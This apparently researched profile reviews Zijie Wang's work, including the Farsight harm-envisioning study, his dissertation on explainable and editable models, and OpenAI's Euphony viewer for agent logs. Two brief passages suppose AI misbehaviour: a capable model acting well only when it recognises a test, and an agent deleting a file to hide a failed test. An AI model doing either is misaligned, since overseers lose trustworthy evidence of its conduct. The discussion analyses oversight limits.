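Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Fourteen used the full tool, and fourteen used Farsight Lite, which has the symbol and the sidebar but no tree. The other fourteen used a document that combined Microsoft's guide to thinking about harms with a published list of harm types. Everyone first had ten minutes to list possible harms of an email summarizer without help. They then used their assigned tool to list harms of a program that detects toxic comments. After that, they had ten minutes to list harms of an article summarizer, again without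 help.

People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in their last list than in their first (p = 0.0028), and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more (p = 0.0003). Those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. The change of topic is unlikely to explain the gains, because all three groups had the same topics in the same order. However, the statistical tests covered only the change within each group, not the differences between groups.

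The result is also no evidence that the tree, the most elaborate part of the tool, helps people list more harms by themselves. Wang and colleagues wrote that the full version did better than Farsight Lite on every measure, but Lite had the larger gain on this measure. The tree may have changed which harms people thought of. After using the full tool, more participants considered people an application affects indirectly and harms that lead to further harms. One engineer said he had started from "a very broad feature perspective" and later thought more about the people using the product.

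In a second comparison, 28 of the participants used both the document and one version of Farsight, in varying order. They listed about four more harms with either version than with the document. This is much weaker evidence about the participants' own thinking, because they could fill their lists with LLM-written harms they agreed with. They also found both versions easier to use than the document.

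To check whether the longer lists were also better, seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated the likelihood and severity of the harms without knowing which tool had produced them. They found no significant difference in either, but they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, three of them rated the likelihood that a bad summary would damage a journalist's reputation at 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. With so little agreement, the ratings could easily have missed a real difference in quality. The best-supported conclusion is that Farsight helped technology workers think of more harms shortly after using it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted.

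### False alarms, borrowed lists and action

Farsight's symbol measures how much a prompt resembles past news reports, not how dangerous the application is. The team set the cut-offs using the best-matching report for each of 1,000 prompts by Google employees, choosing values so that 20% of these matches scored below 0.69 and 70% below 0.75. About four in five of those prompts therefore had at least one report that Farsight would count as relevant, whether or not they posed much risk. If most prompts bring up reports, users may learn to ignore the symbol, as hospital staff do with alarms that go off too often. Farsight could also miss a new kind of harm, since there would be no past reports to match.

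The participants saw some of these problems. When they worked on a math tutor, several of the related articles were about LLMs making things up in general, and they rated the list of incidents lower than the rest of the tool. The LLM also suggested that scammers might use the tutor to explain investment schemes to victims. Some participants dismissed this as unrealistic, while others said even far-fetched ideas helped them think more broadly. A false alarm in a brainstorming tool takes little attention, but false alarms take more if the tool interrupts people every day.

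A developer who relies on an LLM for the list may also read 30 plausible harms and assume that the list is complete, though the LLM may omit harms to groups that its training data rarely mentions. The lists can also look more varied than they are. For the toxic-comment detector, Farsight listed the same harm for moderators, social media users, advertisers and customer service agents, who might each "feel frustrated or anxious about the accuracy of the AI tool". Wang and colleagues raised the question of bias and made the tree editable partly to keep people thinking. The participants' unaided lists suggest that they had learned something from the tool, but people who might suffer the harms took no part in writing or rating them. Talking to a few patients could reveal a danger in a medical translator that neither the developer nor the LLM had listed.

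It is also unclear whether awareness of harms changes products. Without being asked, some participants proposed letting people appeal the toxic-comment detector's decisions or having humans review them, and one said he would reconsider building it. But the study used sample applications that nobody planned to release, so it could not show whether anyone would follow through. Other participants found the warnings discouraging because Farsight offered no remedies. One said the tool was "adding anxiety", and another worried that people have an "empathy quota" that such warnings might use up. The team later added links to safety resources to the exported file. The links give developers somewhere to start, but developers still need the time and authority to make changes, and some told the researchers that they had little incentive to look for harms.

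### Running AI on the user's device

Farsight sends prompts to an LLM on a company's servers, but Wang also built tools that run on the user's own device. Wang and Chau (2023) gave the main reasons in *WebSHAP*: private data stays with the user, the tool works on almost anything with a browser, and the results can update as soon as the user changes an input. WebSHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction by replacing some inputs with typical values and seeing how the prediction changes. A loan applicant could use it to see what counted against them without sending their finances to a server. It runs more slowly than the standard Python version. *MeMemo* (2024) uses embeddings to find relevant passages in a person's files, within the browser, so that an LLM can use them in its answers. The files stay entirely private only if the LLM also runs on the device, because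 otherwise the passages go to a server with the prompt. The paper received an honorable mention for best short paper at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval. *Wordflow* (2024), an editor for writing, running and sharing prompts, also supports LLMs that run on the device. These models have to be small enough for an ordinary computer, so users may get weaker answers in exchange for privacy.

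## The dissertation, its awards and work at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Wang brought his main projects together in his dissertation, which he defended on July 26, 2024. He lists six committee members on his home page: his adviser, Polo Chau; Munmun De Choudhury, Judy Hoffman and Lauren Wilcox; and two researchers he knew from his Microsoft internship, Rich Caruana and Jenn Wortman Vaughan. Caruana and Vaughan had both worked with him on GAM Changer, and Vaughan also co-wrote the GAM Coach paper. The committee therefore included people who had helped with the work they were examining, which is common in American PhD programs, where the adviser normally sits on the committee.

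### The argument of the dissertation

In the dissertation's abstract, Wang says that developers and the people affected by AI often can't see how a model makes its predictions, which leaves both groups "powerless" to align models with their values. He proposes explaining AI to everyone, letting people guide it, and building both practices into the tools that developers already use. The part on explanation covers CNN Explainer, WizMap and DiffusionDB, and the part on guidance covers GAM Changer and GAM Coach. Farsight, which shows warnings where developers write their prompts, is his example of building these practices into existing tools.

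Wang didn't think explaining a model was enough. In one of his 2024 slides, someone asks for an explanation of a model and learns that it relied on age and height. The person hadn't expected height to matter, so the explanation has exposed a possible fault, but they can't fix it without a way to change the model.

Tools for changing a model are also useful only if people adopt them. Wang told Georgia Tech in 2025 that during his PhD and internships he had seen "a strong need for practical tools" for designing AI around people. He wanted these tools to "fit into existing workflows". In the Farsight interviews, one engineer admitted to avoiding compliance tools unless they were compulsory, which supports his view.

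Wang made several smaller tools for data scientists who work in computational notebooks. StickyLand (2022) extends the notebook program Jupyter. In a long notebook, people have to scroll back and forth between their code and their charts. StickyLand lets them drag a piece out of the page so that it stays on the screen, have it run again automatically, and combine several pieces into a dashboard. Wang explained on the social network Bluesky that for SuperNOVA (2024), he and his co-authors surveyed more than 160 visualization tools for notebooks, using a collection of over eight million public notebooks. In his slides, he suggested the code editor VS Code, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and the chat service Discord as places for human-centered AI tools.

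The weakest step in the argument is the claim that understanding AI gives people power over it. A rejected loan applicant may know why a bank's model turned them down and still have no say in how the bank lends. People can also influence a model without understanding it, as the Stable Diffusion users in DiffusionDB did by trying one phrase after another. Explanation gives people the most power when the model is simple enough to edit and they have the authority to edit it, as the physicians who worked on GAM Changer did. A right to appeal may matter more than a better explanation to most people affected by AI, because they have neither a model they can edit nor the authority to change it.

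Wang also writes in the abstract that DiffusionDB had received more than two million data requests through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The figure shows considerable interest, but not how many researchers used the data, because a program that downloads a large dataset in pieces can make many requests.

### Awards

Wang announced on December 6, 2024, that Forbes had put him on its 30 Under 30 list in Science for 2025. Georgia Tech reported that Forbes chose him for his dissertation. It also reported that 15 people connected with the university appeared across nine of the lists, and that Wang was the only one on the Science list.

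In 2025 he received an Outstanding Dissertation Award from SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery's human-computer interaction group and the largest association in that field. He was one of five winners, and SIGCHI scheduled the award presentation for its CHI conference in Yokohama, Japan, which began on April 25. Fred Hohman, another of Chau's students and a co-author of CNN Explainer, won the same award in 2022. Under the rules in SIGCHI's *Outstanding Dissertation Award*, candidates must be members, may enter only once, and must have published at least one paper at a SIGCHI conference or in one of the association's journals on human-computer interaction.

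In 2025, the dissertation also won the Best PhD Thesis Award from Georgia Tech's chapter of Sigma Xi, a scientific honor society, and the Outstanding Dissertation Award from the university's College of Computing.

These awards are good evidence that specialists admired the research. They add no evidence about whether CNN Explainer improves learning or Farsight leads to safer products, because dissertation judges assess existing studies rather than run new ones.

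### What Wang means by alignment

In September 2024, a month after he joined OpenAI, Wang presented his research in slides for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. One slide sorts his papers by field, with CNN Explainer under "AI Education", Farsight and Angler under "Responsible AI", and GAM Changer and GAM Coach under "AI Alignment".

By alignment Wang means making a model's behavior agree with people's knowledge and values. His slides give four reasons why someone might edit a model for this purpose:

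- The model has learned an implausible pattern, such as a lower risk of pneumonia death for older people.
- It treats people differently because of a protected attribute, such as race or sex.
- The law requires a prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises.
- The data contain mistakes, missing values or unusual cases that distort the model.

Only the reason about protected attributes mainly concerns values. For the others, someone who knows the medicine, the law or the data can often say what the curve should look like. Values still affect the details, as when the physician editing the sepsis model preferred false alarms to missed cases. But much of what Wang calls alignment is people who know the subject correcting errors.

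He also presents "Model Editing is a Common Practice" on one slide as a finding of the GAM Changer study. But the seven participants had volunteered to try an editing tool, so the study can't show how common editing is among data scientists in general.

GAM Coach fits the label less well than GAM Changer because it doesn't change the model, which the applicant still has to satisfy. Suppose a lender's model unfairly penalizes people who rent their homes. GAM Coach might help one renter get a loan by suggesting that they ask for less money, but the next renter would face the same penalty. Someone at the lender would need a tool like GAM Changer to remove it.

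Many AI safety researchers use "alignment" for a different problem, which is whether a highly capable model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI's researchers often use the word this way. OpenAI's alignment research blog introduces an essay by Jakub Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*, about the challenge of keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that wants to monitor how and when "unsafe behaviors and goals" emerge during training.

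A GAM doesn't raise this problem because it only adds up numbers from its curves. It has no plans, takes no actions, and gives the same answer to the same inputs whether or not anyone is checking. A physician who flattens the curve for patients over 100 can see the whole change and knows it will stay in place.

When a model writes software or carries out other long tasks, its developers have to infer its goals from what it does and writes, because they can't read those goals off a curve. Training it to behave better in one situation may not change what it does in another, and if it can recognize a test, it might behave well only during tests. GAM Changer's success with small, readable models is therefore little reason to expect that people could correct a highly capable model in the same way.

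Both kinds of alignment require someone to decide what a model should do. The seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer could not agree on a small part of one curve in a loan model. People are likely to disagree far more about a general-purpose model that millions use.

The dangers in Wang's W3C slides were all failures of products that people were already using. He showed news headlines about YouTube wrongly banning a live show, Facebook failing to block hate speech, a man who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot, and a lawyer who submitted court citations that ChatGPT had made up. He then asked how to create AI systems "that people can trust and enjoy". In the slides, the Georgia Tech interview and his Bluesky posts, Wang takes no position on catastrophic risks from AI or on how governments should regulate it.

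### Safety researcher at OpenAI

Wang started at OpenAI on August 13, 2024, in what he called his first full-time role. He gave his title as research engineer in the W3C slides, but he has since described himself as a safety researcher in his GitHub profile. He last updated the profile text in February 2026, and the description was still there in June 2026. He doesn't mention there his team or the safety problems he works on.

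OpenAI (2025) lists a "Jay Wang" among several hundred contributors in its announcement of o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. This may be Zijie Wang, who was working at the company by then. However, OpenAI has also employed a designer named Justin Jay Wang, who later moved to the software company Cursor, according to LLMpeople's *Justin Jay Wang*. Even if the researcher is the person listed, the entry gives no role, so it doesn't show what he did for the models.

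He has also kept making small tools of his own. In February 2025 he promoted RecRec, a website for researchers who need recommendation letters for a job or a visa. It looks through the people who have cited a researcher's papers and suggests some who may know the work well enough to write a letter.

### Euphony

The OpenAI project most visibly connected with Wang is Euphony, which the company released in April 2026. Euphony is a free viewer for records of what AI models have written and done. It is useful mainly for examining the work of agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and revising the result. A developer who wants to know what an agent did may otherwise have to read hundreds of lines of raw data, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI Open-Sources Euphony* (2026).

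Euphony works with conversations in Harmony, OpenAI's format for model conversations, and with the session logs that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, saves automatically when someone runs it from the command line. 정상록 explains in *OpenAI Euphony* that OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on Harmony, which uses special markers to separate messages and their parts. The markers help the software but make the text tiresome for people to read.

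Users can paste a record into Euphony, open a file or enter a web address. The records are in JSON, a text format that stores data in labeled fields, or in JSONL, which has one JSON record on each line. The project's documentation, OpenAI's *Euphony*, sets out how the software decides what to display:

1. If the file is a list of conversations, Euphony displays all of them.
2. If it is a Codex log, Euphony converts it into a conversation and displays the session as a timeline.
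3. If each conversation is inside a larger record, Euphony displays the conversation and treats the remaining fields as information about it.
4. If none of these applies, Euphony displays the data as ordinary JSON.

Suppose a team has tested a model in 500 conversations and saved each one with a score. Euphony would treat the scores as metadata, so a researcher could query for low-scoring conversations, skim them in a grid and open one that looks odd. If that conversation was very long, the researcher could show only messages from a particular sender, to a particular recipient or with a certain type of content, such as code.

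Euphony can also display a Harmony conversation as tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model processes. This could help developers find formatting mistakes that are invisible in the normal view. Developers can also use Euphony to translate messages into English, edit JSONL files, and embed the viewer in their own web pages.

Like most of Wang's earlier tools, Euphony can run entirely in a browser, though some functions use outside services. Translation in the browser-only version, for example, sends the text to OpenAI and requires the user's own API key. An optional server program handles large datasets. OpenAI advises people to run the server program only on their own computers, because an attacker could make a publicly hosted copy fetch any web address the attacker chose.

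A viewer like this can make checking an agent's work much less tedious, but people still have to decide what to look for. None of the functions in OpenAI's documentation flags suspicious behavior. A timeline also can't show why an agent did something. It can show that an agent deleted a file just after a test failed, but not whether it did so to fix the fault or to hide it. The developer would have to compare other sessions or run further tests to find out.

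Euphony's documentation reports no user study, and interest in the tool has been modest, judging by public figures. It launched on April 25, 2026 on Product Hunt, a site where people vote on new products, and received 98 votes there, according to hunted.space's *Euphony*. By June it had 388 stars on GitHub.

Wang's role in Euphony is uncertain. In June 2026 he had it pinned first on his GitHub profile, ahead of Wordflow, GAM Changer and CNN Explainer, which suggests that he worked on it. It was missing from his list of the research projects he leads and maintains, but that list contains only projects with published papers, so the omission doesn't rule out a leading role.
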